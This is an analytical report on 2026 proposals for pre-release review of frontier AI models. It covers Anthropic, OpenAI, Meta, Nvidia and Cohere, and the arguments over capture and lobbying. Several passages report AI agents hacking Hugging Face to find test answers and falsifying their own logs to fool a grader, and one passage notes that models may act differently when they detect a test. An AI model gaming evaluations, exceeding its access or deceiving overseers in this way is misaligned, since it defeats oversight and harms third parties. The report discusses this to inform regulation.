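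Hashim's claim about existing law is plausible. The government did not need a judge's permission to impose export controls on Anthropic's models in June. The draft would probably have taken away that option, though this would depend on its exact wording. But export controls are a poor tool for keeping a dangerous model from Americans, since they are mainly meant to keep technology from foreigners. The draft would have given the government a clear legal way to block a model completely, but only in the most extreme cases.

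Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. He liked that auditors would work with a company continuously and get better access to information than under the FRONTIER Act. But he thought the draft gave officials almost no power to write new rules and much less power to order an emergency shutdown. He also expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price, the problem that Anthropic's ideas about ratings and random assignment were meant to solve.

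The AI blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused Anthropic of using the last months of a Republican Congress to get rid of important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement. He thought the company feared a government that would use its powers against Anthropic more than one too weak to control everyone.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the framework written as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. Some ideas, he said, such as those in the essay on pace, were too new for the company to have put into legal language.

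This explains why the draft had no limits on the pace of development, but not why it also left out ideas that Anthropic had published four months earlier, such as licences for evaluators and provisional measures.

Cimino pointed out that federal law already overrides state law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. He said the draft kept state liability law and resolved ambiguities in the states' favour. He also argued that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law unless it limits regulation somewhere else. Those members' votes could matter, but in June Anthropic had made a strong federal standard its condition for overriding any state law. The draft's standard was not strong if no official could block a model that risked causing $900 million in damage.

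Stanciuc reported that Anthropic conceded its wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a laboratory's capacity to shut down a model. He also said the aim of the blocking power was to let Commerce ask a court to stop a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. That standard is much easier to meet than an imminent catastrophe, so a bill that adopted it as the legal test would address much of the criticism.

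### The five principles of 30 November

About six weeks after the leak, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out what Amodei called an early outline of possible legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that independent testers would examine the models and the government could block those it considered unsafe. The legislation would also make embedded evaluators compulsory, set a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors, and require companies to meet safety thresholds before they could advance further.

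The speed limit is the newest part. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet build its successors without people, but could in the near future. If companies immediately used each new model to build the next, people would have less and less time to examine each one. He proposed a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports that the period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and that a competent agency could extend it considerably.

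The wait would restrict how a company uses a model internally, so a regulator that only tested models before public release could not enforce it. Someone would have to see which models the researchers were using. Embedded evaluators could do this if they had the same access as employees. But thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories were not yet giving outsiders the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

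Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, much shorter than Amodei recommended for the law. Reuters reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times) that the company might lengthen it. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so it could improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend).

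Amodei also took a firmer position on state laws than the October draft did. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports his view that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He added that companies that complied with the law should still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care.

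Some evidence suggests that the waiting period would achieve less than Amodei wants. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Even if the delay grew in proportion to the wait, 90 days would gain only about six months, while Amodei had hoped for a year or two. These figures come from a single forecasting model, and an agency could choose a much longer wait, but the reasoning seems sound.

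Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI likewise thought that AI progress could still accelerate dramatically under Amodei's plan. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving individual models could let companies continue doing dangerous things with an official stamp. If they are right, the power to block models would not help much, since the regulator would not know when to use it. Some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence altogether, which Amodei opposes.

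Bullock praised the essay but did not believe that Anthropic would act on it. He said the company had supported only one federal bill, the October draft, and that it contained none of the essay's sensible ideas. He proposed writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. Amodei wrote that advocating for such a law would be one of his top priorities. By early December Anthropic had apparently not published a revised bill, so the October draft was still the only legal text showing what it would accept.

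### OpenAI's proposals

In May, in its first proposal of 2026, OpenAI supported a global AI body led by the United States. By July, Altman was promoting the US-led forum, which would offer those it certified access to models and markets.

Such a forum could put pressure on a foreign company by keeping it out of a valuable market. It would have much less power over OpenAI, which already sells its own models at home. Unless Congress required certification before release in the United States, OpenAI could release a model there even if the model failed the forum's tests.

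In June OpenAI published a blueprint for the United States that called for civilian testing at CAISI. Trump's order that month had instead given the lead to the security agencies and the Treasury. A civilian office can more easily publish its methods and test for dangers other than hacking, but an intelligence agency has more secret information about how attackers work. CAISI would need a much larger budget, and its tests alone would not give anyone the power to stop a release.

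In September OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules, after proposing voluntary testing in 2025. It moved closer to Anthropic on outside evaluators too. Altman said that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, and he agreed with Amodei that companies needed to pace frontier AI development, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman wrote that pace had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks.

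In October, however, Altman said he preferred a lighter touch. That can be consistent with mandatory rules, since a law could require every company to test its models and publish the results but let the company decide whether to release a model. It could also mean that he wanted fewer duties than OpenAI had asked for a month earlier.

OpenAI does not appear to have asked for blocking power in any of these proposals. Mandatory rules could include it, but the company has not said who would hold the power or what would trigger it. In 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could refuse or revoke licences, so OpenAI's position in 2026 was still weaker than his original one.

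### One dangerous model under each design

To illustrate the differences, suppose that an independent evaluator finishes testing an unreleased model at noon on a Monday and concludes that it could enable a cyberattack costing $2 billion. The company plans to release the model on Wednesday.

Under Anthropic's October draft, the evaluator must first decide whether the risk is imminent. The company could argue that it isn't, because no criminal has the model yet and one who got it would still have to choose a target and plan an attack. If the evaluator rejects this argument, it has until noon on Thursday to tell the Commerce Department. The model may have been on the market for a day by then, because the draft apparently would not make the company wait.

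Commerce then has to prepare a petition and persuade a judge. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within days or even hours in urgent cases, but a dispute over technical evidence could take weeks. An evaluator that called Commerce on Monday afternoon would save three days, and a responsible company would postpone the release without a court order. In the worst case, though, the public could use the model for several weeks before a judge ruled. If the company had published the model's parameters, the order would come too late to recall the copies.

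Now suppose the evaluator expects damage of $600 million. This is below the $1 billion threshold, so the evaluator has no duty to report within 72 hours and Commerce has no grounds for a petition. Other federal agencies could not step in, and the company alone would decide whether to release the model. This would change only if the attack was also likely to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, for instance by disabling hospitals.

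Nobody can estimate the cost of a future cyberattack this precisely, because the cost depends on how many organisations use the vulnerable software and how quickly they fix it. An honest evaluator might estimate a range of $600 million to $2 billion, and the government's power to act would depend on which end of the range the evaluator thought more likely. An evaluator chosen and paid by the company would have a reason to prefer the lower figure, even if its payment did not formally depend on the result.

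The other designs would treat the same finding differently:

| Design | Who learns of it | Who decides | How soon | With $600 million in damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | The company, then the agency and the public through the evaluator's review | The agency or a court, depending on the option Congress chose | No fixed deadline for the review; a provisional measure is possible if the risk is imminent | Probably no block, if Congress copied California's threshold |
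| Anthropic's draft bill, October | The company, then Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Commerce hears within 72 hours; no reported deadline for the judge | The company decides |
| Amodei's principles, November | The company and its embedded evaluators, then the government | The government | Congress would have to set a deadline | Depends on the threshold Congress sets |
| Testing at CAISI, as OpenAI proposed in June | CAISI and the company | The company, unless new mandatory rules gave an official the power to block | CAISI knows as soon as its tests are finished | The same as with $2 billion |

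The June framework gives no dollar figure, but Anthropic recommended defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, which uses $1 billion. The framework would therefore probably not have helped much with the less costly attack either. Its advantage is in the $2 billion case, where the agency could seek a remedy without showing that the attack was imminent.

The testers OpenAI prefers would be government employees, so the government would learn of a danger soonest. They would also have no client to please. But they could only warn the company and other officials, who might then use whatever powers they already had.

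### Should a judge have to approve a block?

Anthropic had good reasons to want a judge involved. The Straits Times noted that the Pentagon banned the company in February and that the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A judge would have required officials to present evidence and heard the company's answer. Other developers would also have learned from the written decision what kind of flaw was serious enough to suspend a model.

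Arbitrary orders are a danger to other companies as well as Anthropic, because any president could use an emergency power to punish a company that criticised him or to help its competitor. Bullock, who wants strong rules, accepted that even people who take safety seriously might limit the shutdown power if they did not trust the executive branch to use it responsibly.

The main drawback of a court hearing is delay. A judge who has never worked with a frontier model would have to choose between the government's experts and the developer's, who know the model far better. Commerce would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent before anything had happened. Some of its evidence might be classified, which would slow the hearing further. Meanwhile, the company could keep selling the model, and hackers could keep using it.

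Courts can check an order afterwards instead. The FAA can ground an aircraft at once in an emergency, and the owner can then challenge the decision. The provisional measure Anthropic suggested in June would work similarly. In the $2 billion case, Commerce could stop the release on Tuesday and have perhaps two weeks to convince a judge before the order lapsed. If Commerce was wrong, the company would lose two weeks of sales. That is a real cost, but Anthropic chose to delay its next model by at least six weeks without any incident.

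A hostile administration could still abuse provisional orders by issuing one after another, so Congress would have to forbid a second order on the same evidence. With that limit, a provisional order seems better than the October draft's requirement of advance approval, at least for dangers that could cause harm within days. For slower problems, such as a company that keeps missing its reports, the regulator doesn't have the same need to act before a judge has heard the case.

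Requiring judicial approval can stop Commerce from blocking a model for political reasons, but a judge cannot make Commerce file a petition against a company that the president likes. Under the October draft, no other federal agency could have acted in its place. Congress could reduce this problem by letting the evaluator go to court when Commerce does nothing, or by making Commerce publish its reasons for not acting.

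## Which companies oppose pre-release review, and how strong are their reasons?

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much power a regulator should have, but both want outsiders to test frontier models. Other technology companies objected to the 2026 campaign for oversight, for different reasons. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sees no need for new laws. Meta would show the government its models early, as long as no release has to wait for a fixed review. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, accepts that AI needs rules but doesn't want the largest American laboratories to write them.

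### Meta: early access without a waiting period

The fullest case against a fixed review is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published on 10 August. A few days earlier, a Meta model had hacked another company, according to Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026).

Zuckerberg thinks safety comes from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Likewise, he argues, one person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair their own systems. He most fears that leading laboratories will train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

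He therefore proposes that laboratories give the government training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The companies would also lend engineers, so that officials could find and fix weaknesses in critical systems before the model's release. He opposes "a rigid process and review timeline" for every release because even a month's delay could end the United States' lead. But he concedes that American laboratories may sometimes be more than a few months ahead, and that taking more time could then be safer.

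Pielemeier and colleagues conclude that Meta rejects the premise of pre-release review. This slightly overstates Meta's position, since under Zuckerberg's proposal officials would see the leading models before the public, and he uses the word "review" for this. He rejects a fixed waiting period, and he doesn't propose letting officials stop a release if they found something alarming.

Access to a model during training could reveal a danger months before a test of the finished model would. It can't replace that test, because developers often add much of a model's skill as an agent late in training. An early checkpoint may therefore look harmless even if the finished model is dangerous.

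Zuckerberg is less confident about biology. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would control dangerous materials, speed up the approval of new treatments, and change the strategy if harmful examples appear. This approach is reasonable for small attacks that people can learn from, but an engineered pandemic could be catastrophic the first time it happens.

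Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta is also giving its board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to check whether each model meets them. Zuckerberg would like an industry-wide version of this arrangement. The board is a weak check on him because he controls most of Meta's shareholder votes and can replace its directors. Pielemeier and colleagues point out that his essay does not mention outside audits. Seven weeks later, Meta signed the White House Accord, which commits it to hiring an outside auditor.

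### Nvidia: existing law is enough

Huang sells chips to nearly all the laboratories that asked for oversight, and he has dismissed their warnings more bluntly than Zuckerberg. Taha reported that Huang said the prediction that AI could destroy humanity was "not grounded on science" and thanked Trump for "seeing through" it. According to Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*, Huang argued that a company should hold back a product if it doubts the product is safe. He thought market forces already gave companies enough reason to do so, and that no new laws or regulations were necessary.

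In an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, Huang said he was not against regulation but wanted officials to apply existing laws. If laboratories really could not contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* reported that he also mentioned civil and perhaps criminal liability.

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it mostly takes effect after the harm, and a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its value. OpenAI was subject to liability laws in July, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face, which Nvidia has since bought. Closing unsafe laboratories, as Huang suggests, also requires someone to check whether a laboratory can contain its experiments. No federal agency has that job, and CAISI sees only what companies choose to show it. Huang's position would be more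 convincing if he supported an inspector with a right of access.

Nvidia could put pressure on laboratories itself. In October, Huang told Bloomberg that he would stop supplying chips to a customer that was building unsafe AI, though he would talk to the company first. He called the case hypothetical and thought the level of concern was unwarranted. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* also reported that Nvidia was giving British researchers $250 million worth of computing time over five years to study safeguards and ways to control AI agents. Because Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, its refusal to sell could hurt a laboratory more than most fines. But Huang would be making a regulator's decision in private, and the customer would have no hearing or right of appeal.

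### Cohere: rules, but not from the largest laboratories

On 12 September Amodei asked for help with competition law so that laboratories could agree on the pace of development. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, replied the next day in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, calling the plan a cartel that used safety as a pretext. He wrote that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who sets them. He also warned that hacking attacks were becoming cheaper faster than defences were improving.

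Gomez gave two historical examples. In 1975 the SEC designated three credit-rating agencies whose ratings it would use in its capital rules, and never published criteria for other firms to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were complex and dangerous, so manufacturers had to control who sold and repaired them.

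The ratings example is a good argument for publishing the criteria a regulator uses to choose evaluators. It also suggests that publishing them is not enough, since the three established rating agencies kept most of the market after Congress opened registration to others in 2006. An AI regulator might have to do more to help new evaluators, for instance by assigning them some of the work.

Gomez told an investment summit on 15 September that solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry, and that countries should coordinate them. Karadeglia and Lord (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that he also praised Trump for opposing self-regulation. The praise was odd because Trump also opposed new government rules, and two weeks later he signed an accord under which companies monitor themselves.

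Kervin (2026) reported in *AI companies need to show their work* that Gomez also disputes predictions of doom. But he is much closer to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants compulsory government standards, than to Huang. A public regulator with published standards would resolve most of his complaint, unlike the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are building.

### Investors and the open-weight letter

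Investors such as Marc Andreessen have opposed approval requirements since 2023, and David Sacks brought much the same argument to the White House. Trade associations are more divided. TechNet fought even California's disclosure rules, while the Software and Information Industry Association asked the federal government for a formal process.

In July many investors joined a broader campaign for open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) identified the trigger as the debut of Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the performance of the best American models. News outlets soon reported that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Four days after those reports, on 24 July, Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter from 25 companies, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and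 Palantir. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them.

Google, OpenAI and Cohere signed within days, while Anthropic stayed out. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst wrote that AI would be a tool of "tech oligarchy control" unless its users controlled it, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which contains the full text. They included Amazon, IBM, SpaceX, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group for start-ups.

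The signatories asked government to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, while accepting that the law should deal with unlawful copying of closed models. They admitted that a developer loses control of an open-weight model after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

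Google could sign because the letter does not mention pre-release review or a standards body. The letter also endorses rigorous evaluation and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The immediate threat was a ban on a whole category of models, which Google had not proposed in June. Google also publishes open models.

The letter may conflict with a later, compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan, in which an open model that failed its tests could not enter the American market. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They could accept the compulsory stage if a test result counts as a demonstration, but not if someone has to be hurt first. The vague wording made it easier for companies with very different policies to sign.

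Signing was therefore a poor guide to a company's views on testing. OpenAI signed, then asked for mandatory national safety rules less than two months later. Amodei did not sign, but he wrote on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

| Who | What they oppose | What they accept |
|---|---|---|
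| Meta | A fixed review period before every release | Government access to models during training; safety criteria approved by its own board |
| Nvidia | New laws and regulations | Enforcement of existing law; closing laboratories that cannot contain their experiments |
| Cohere | Standards written by the largest American laboratories | Government rules, made in consultation with industry |
| Signatories of the open-weight letter | Premature restrictions on open models | Evaluation, red teaming, and protections tied to demonstrated harms |

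### Would a month's delay help China?

Zuckerberg writes that AI companies copy innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is extremely valuable. If the American lead were only two months, a 30-day review would use up half of it, which would be a serious drawback.

The delay from a pre-release review would not grow with each new model. Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 March and a Chinese company matches it on 1 September. The American company would have the better product on the market for six months without a review, or about five with a 30-day review. Its researchers would keep working during the review, so the next model would also come out about a month late and the lead would again be about five months. The lead would shrink further only if lost sales or a lack of user feedback slowed the company's later research.

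The loss could be less than a month. BetaKit noted that the Trump administration has accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. A company can't easily distil a model it can't yet use, so a later American release would also delay this kind of copying.

How much a month matters depends on the size of the lead, and the opponents have been vague about that. In November 2025 Huang said that China was "nanoseconds behind" (Asianet Newsable, *Jensen Huang Warns China Just 'Nanoseconds' Behind US In AI Race*), which is a slogan rather than an estimate. The same month he complained that American rules could multiply into "50 new regulations", which is more an argument against separate state laws than against one federal review. Zuckerberg's range is from less than a month to more than a few months. Hassabis thought in July that open-weight models could match the hacking abilities of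 2026 within 18 months.

Kimi K3 is the best evidence that the lead is short. The State of AI described its results as near-frontier. But people could compare it only with models they had access to, and American laboratories keep newer ones in-house. That same month, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Under a pre-release review, the company could continue its research, and the government would get the model before the public did. The review would therefore cost American companies some sales abroad but do much less harm to the country's military or scientific position.

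Kimi K3 is a bigger problem for supporters of an American regulator than for opponents. If a Chinese company can publish a similar model a few months later, blocking the American one delays access by only those few months. The delay is still valuable if banks, hospitals and power companies use it to fix their software, since they can learn from tests of the best American model what attackers will soon be able to download. Zuckerberg wants that early warning too. The remaining dispute with him is whether a company must delay release when the fixes aren't ready.

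### Can a review work when anyone can copy the model?

Some opponents see little point in reviewing an open-weight model because a regulator can't recall it once it is released. For a model built in the United States, this is a better argument for testing before release than against it.

The test would have to be stricter for an open model than for a closed one. Anyone who downloads the parameters can retrain the model and remove its safeguards, so testers should do the same and measure what the altered model can do. Most open models would probably pass, because even without safeguards they are well behind the most capable models.

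Zvi, the blogger who attacked Anthropic's draft bill, writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that some supporters of open models object even to bills that would not restrict them in practice. He argues that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model. He is right about models with dangerous abilities, since criminals would use the exempt ones. But exempting weaker models does little harm and protects most of the start-ups and universities that rely on them.

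The objection is much harder to answer for foreign models. The government could ban American cloud companies from hosting a Chinese model that had failed its tests, and most legitimate businesses would stop using it, but hackers would not. Michele Catasta of Replit, a software company that signed the letter, told Fortune (2026) that a ban on Chinese models would set an awful precedent. It would also deprive many honest users of a cheap model without doing much to stop criminals. Only an agreement with the developer's government could get such a model to testers before publication.

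Open models also help defenders. Zuckerberg points out that Hugging Face used widely available open models to deal with its security incident. The signatories argue that outside researchers can find more of a model's flaws when they can examine its parameters. This is a strong point for hacking, because the same model that finds a weakness can often help repair it.

Biology may be different. Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case. He wants pre-release testing to settle such questions. Testing can show how much a model helps an attacker, but it can't show how quickly a country could vaccinate its population.

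Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that examined Anthropic's proposals for open models, observed that the most instructive incident of the summer, the attack on Hugging Face, involved a closed laboratory's agents rather than open weights. The attack is good evidence against the view that closed models are safe by default. It supports closer oversight inside laboratories, but that oversight would do nothing about a dangerous model that another company had already published.

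### Is testing good enough to decide releases?

Opponents' objections about the science of testing are stronger. Gomez asks for standards based on evidence, and Nguyen and colleagues, who favour oversight, agree that no settled science of frontier assessment exists yet. In the July incident, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because they expected to find some of the answers to their test there, then altered the records of their own activity to trick an automated grader. A regulator that relied on a similar grader could give a dangerous model a good score.

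However, a test is more reliable when it finds a dangerous ability than when it finds none. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a company network, testers have shown that it can hack, and officials can act on that without a complete theory of AI. If it fails to break in, the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, or the model may have held back. Current tests can therefore support blocking a model much better than they can support promising that it is safe. A regulator that presented a pass as a guarantee would create the false sense of security that Newsom warned about in 2024.

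The quality of the evidence also depends on which danger is being tested. Testers can measure hacking ability by letting a model attack a practice network. Nobody can run a comparable experiment with a pandemic, so testers of biological risk rely on exam questions and supervised laboratory tasks, which may not predict what a real attacker would achieve. Loss of control is probably the hardest to test, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is in a test. This is a reason to start by giving a regulator the power to block releases over hacking risk, and to add other dangers as the tests improve.

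Even with a perfect test, officials would have to decide how much danger to accept. In the June dispute over Anthropic's models, more research might have clarified what the jailbreak made possible, but someone would still have had to judge whether that was tolerable.

Immature tests also don't justify leaving the decision to companies, which would have to rely on much the same tests as a regulator. Meta's board has to judge whether each model meets its safety criteria, and Huang wants companies to release only products they are confident in. Tests too weak for a regulator would be too weak for these judgments as well, and companies would also lose money by delaying a release.

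### Would review give a few companies more power?

Writers with quite different politics support Gomez's charge of a cartel. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) focuses on the embedded evaluators that Anthropic accepted and then asked governments to require of its competitors. This looks like a classic way to raise rivals' costs. The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who support a rule on moral grounds and people who profit from it, because preachers and illegal liquor sellers both benefited from bans on selling alcohol. In Il Foglio's view, Amodei fills both roles. He also did not explain the basis for his warning about a botnet within 6 to 12 months.

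AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* describes how a company that helps set the safety threshold for a type of model also influences when a competitor's model can reach the market. The company could favour tests that suit its own models, or demand paperwork that it has already prepared.

The financial thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would protect start-ups from this only until they grew into serious competitors. Government-written standards, open to public comment, would reduce that problem more than a higher threshold would.

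The choice of evaluators also matters. The American Conservative reported that Anthropic had hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. It also noted that a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has helped fund METR, works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. That link is indirect and does not show that METR's work favours Anthropic. The Accenture contract is a more obvious conflict of interest, because an evaluator that earns about $200 million a year from one client has a strong reason to please it. The random assignment and shared fund that Anthropic suggested in June would largely solve the problem, but its October draft let companies pay their own evaluators.

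The critics also tend to assume that power would be spread more evenly without a regulator. But in June, with no formal regulator, only companies the government had approved could use GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5. With published rules, other companies would at least have known how to get approval.

Zuckerberg's fear that laboratories will keep powerful models for themselves is a more serious objection to some proposals. If a regulator can block only public release, the developer can keep using the model in its own research while everyone else waits, and it might pull further ahead. A regulator could limit this by also restricting internal use, as Amodei proposed in November, or by letting independent researchers study the blocked model under secure conditions.

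Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a good case for giving outside scientists access to the most advanced AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on such AI only if a few secretive companies allow it. He thinks this harms safety because outsiders can't find and correct the laboratories' mistakes. A review that gave university researchers a right to test the models would change that, but leaving every decision to the companies would not.

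## Do commercial interests explain the split?

Critics such as Gomez accuse the leading laboratories of using safety rules to hold back competitors. The laboratories could reply that Meta and Nvidia also profit from their own positions. Both accusations rest on the hypothesis that companies support rules that cost their rivals more than themselves and oppose rules that threaten their business model.

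Critics can find a selfish motive for almost any position, so the hypothesis that commercial interests explain the split is useful only if some facts would count against it. Such facts would include a company asking for a rule that put it at a disadvantage, a company changing its position while its business stayed the same, or companies with nearly identical businesses disagreeing.

### How a costly rule can make a company richer

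Economists call the strategy "raising rivals' costs", a phrase that Steven Salop and David Scheffman introduced in 1983. If a rule raises a competitor's costs by more than a company's own, the competitor may have to charge higher prices, spend less on research or leave the market. The company gains overall if the customers who switch to it bring in more profit than the rule costs it.

An example with invented numbers shows how a large company could profit from a safety rule. A safety review costs every developer $20 million a year, which is 0.05% of revenue for a company with revenue of $40 billion and 10% for one with revenue of $200 million. If the smaller company normally makes a profit of $15 million, the review turns this into a loss of $5 million. If it then closes, and half its customers, who spend $100 million a year, move to the larger company, that company gains $40 million in profit,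 assuming it keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar. After paying $20 million for the review, it is $20 million better off than it was without the rule.

If the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the smaller company would pay nothing and stay in business, while the larger one would still pay $20 million and gain no customers. But if the smaller company grew to $510 million, it would lose the exemption, and the review would cost about 4% of its revenue, nearly 80 times the larger company's share.

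The cost of a waiting period, by contrast, depends on how much a company sells. Suppose a new model would raise either company's revenue by 15%. That is $6 billion a year for the larger company, so a 30-day delay would cost it about $500 million, or 25 times as much as the review. The smaller company would lose about $2.5 million.

| Invented rule | Company earning $40 billion | Company earning $200 million |
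|---|---|---|
| Review, no exemption | $20 million (0.05% of revenue) | $20 million (10%) |
| Review and 30-day delay, no exemption | $520 million (1.3%) | $22.5 million (11.3%) |
| Review and 30-day delay, small companies exempt | $520 million (1.3%) | Nothing |

The example may overstate the cost of delay, because a model released a month late may also stay on sale a month longer. But it shows that whom a rule helps depends on its details. A laboratory that wanted to drive out start-ups would ask for an expensive review with no exemption and no delay. Hassabis proposed nearly the opposite, and Anthropic's June framework would also have exempted nearly all start-ups.

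Companies just above the threshold have the most to fear from such plans. Developers of powerful open-weight models are also vulnerable, because they give their models away and may have little income from them to pay for a review.

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* applied the capture argument to OpenAI's request in September. OpenAI wanted common testing protocols, incident reporting, monitoring for misalignment, and alignment evaluations that models must pass before deployment. The Next Web argued that well-funded laboratories already do all of this, whereas a smaller company would need a new department to comply. If so, the rules would cost OpenAI very little, and even a modest cost to its competitors would leave it better off. However, OpenAI asked for rules based on capability, which should exempt most small developers. Strictly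 enforced evaluations could also delay OpenAI's own releases.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulation instead of seeking new barriers. It also warns that other groups, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers, could capture an AI regulator and use it to protect their work from automation.

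### What companies spend on lobbying

Companies must disclose how much they spend on lobbying the federal government. Eight large technology companies spent $71 million in 2025, according to the advocacy group Issue One (Particle, *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*). Meta accounted for more than a third of this.

The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) published the figures for early 2026, which also came from Issue One. Anthropic's total for 2025 comes from Quartz (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports Meta's spending for the third quarter of 2026, and *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026) reports the other three companies' spending for the same quarter.

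| Company | All of 2025 | January to March 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $7.1 million | $5.9 million |
| Nvidia | Almost $5 million | $1.3 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.6 million | $2.1 million |
| OpenAI | Almost $3 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |

Nvidia's figures are the least certain, since Infobae puts its 2025 lobbying spending at $6 million. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight reported in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. The individual figures add up to only about $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a different legal definition of lobbying in its reports.

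All three companies set quarterly records for lobbying spending, although Anthropic wanted a regulator with blocking power and Nvidia wanted no new laws. The totals therefore don't show which side a company is on. Meta's total is also hard to interpret because the largest companies lobby on many other subjects, such as privacy, copyright and digital taxes, as Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) noted.

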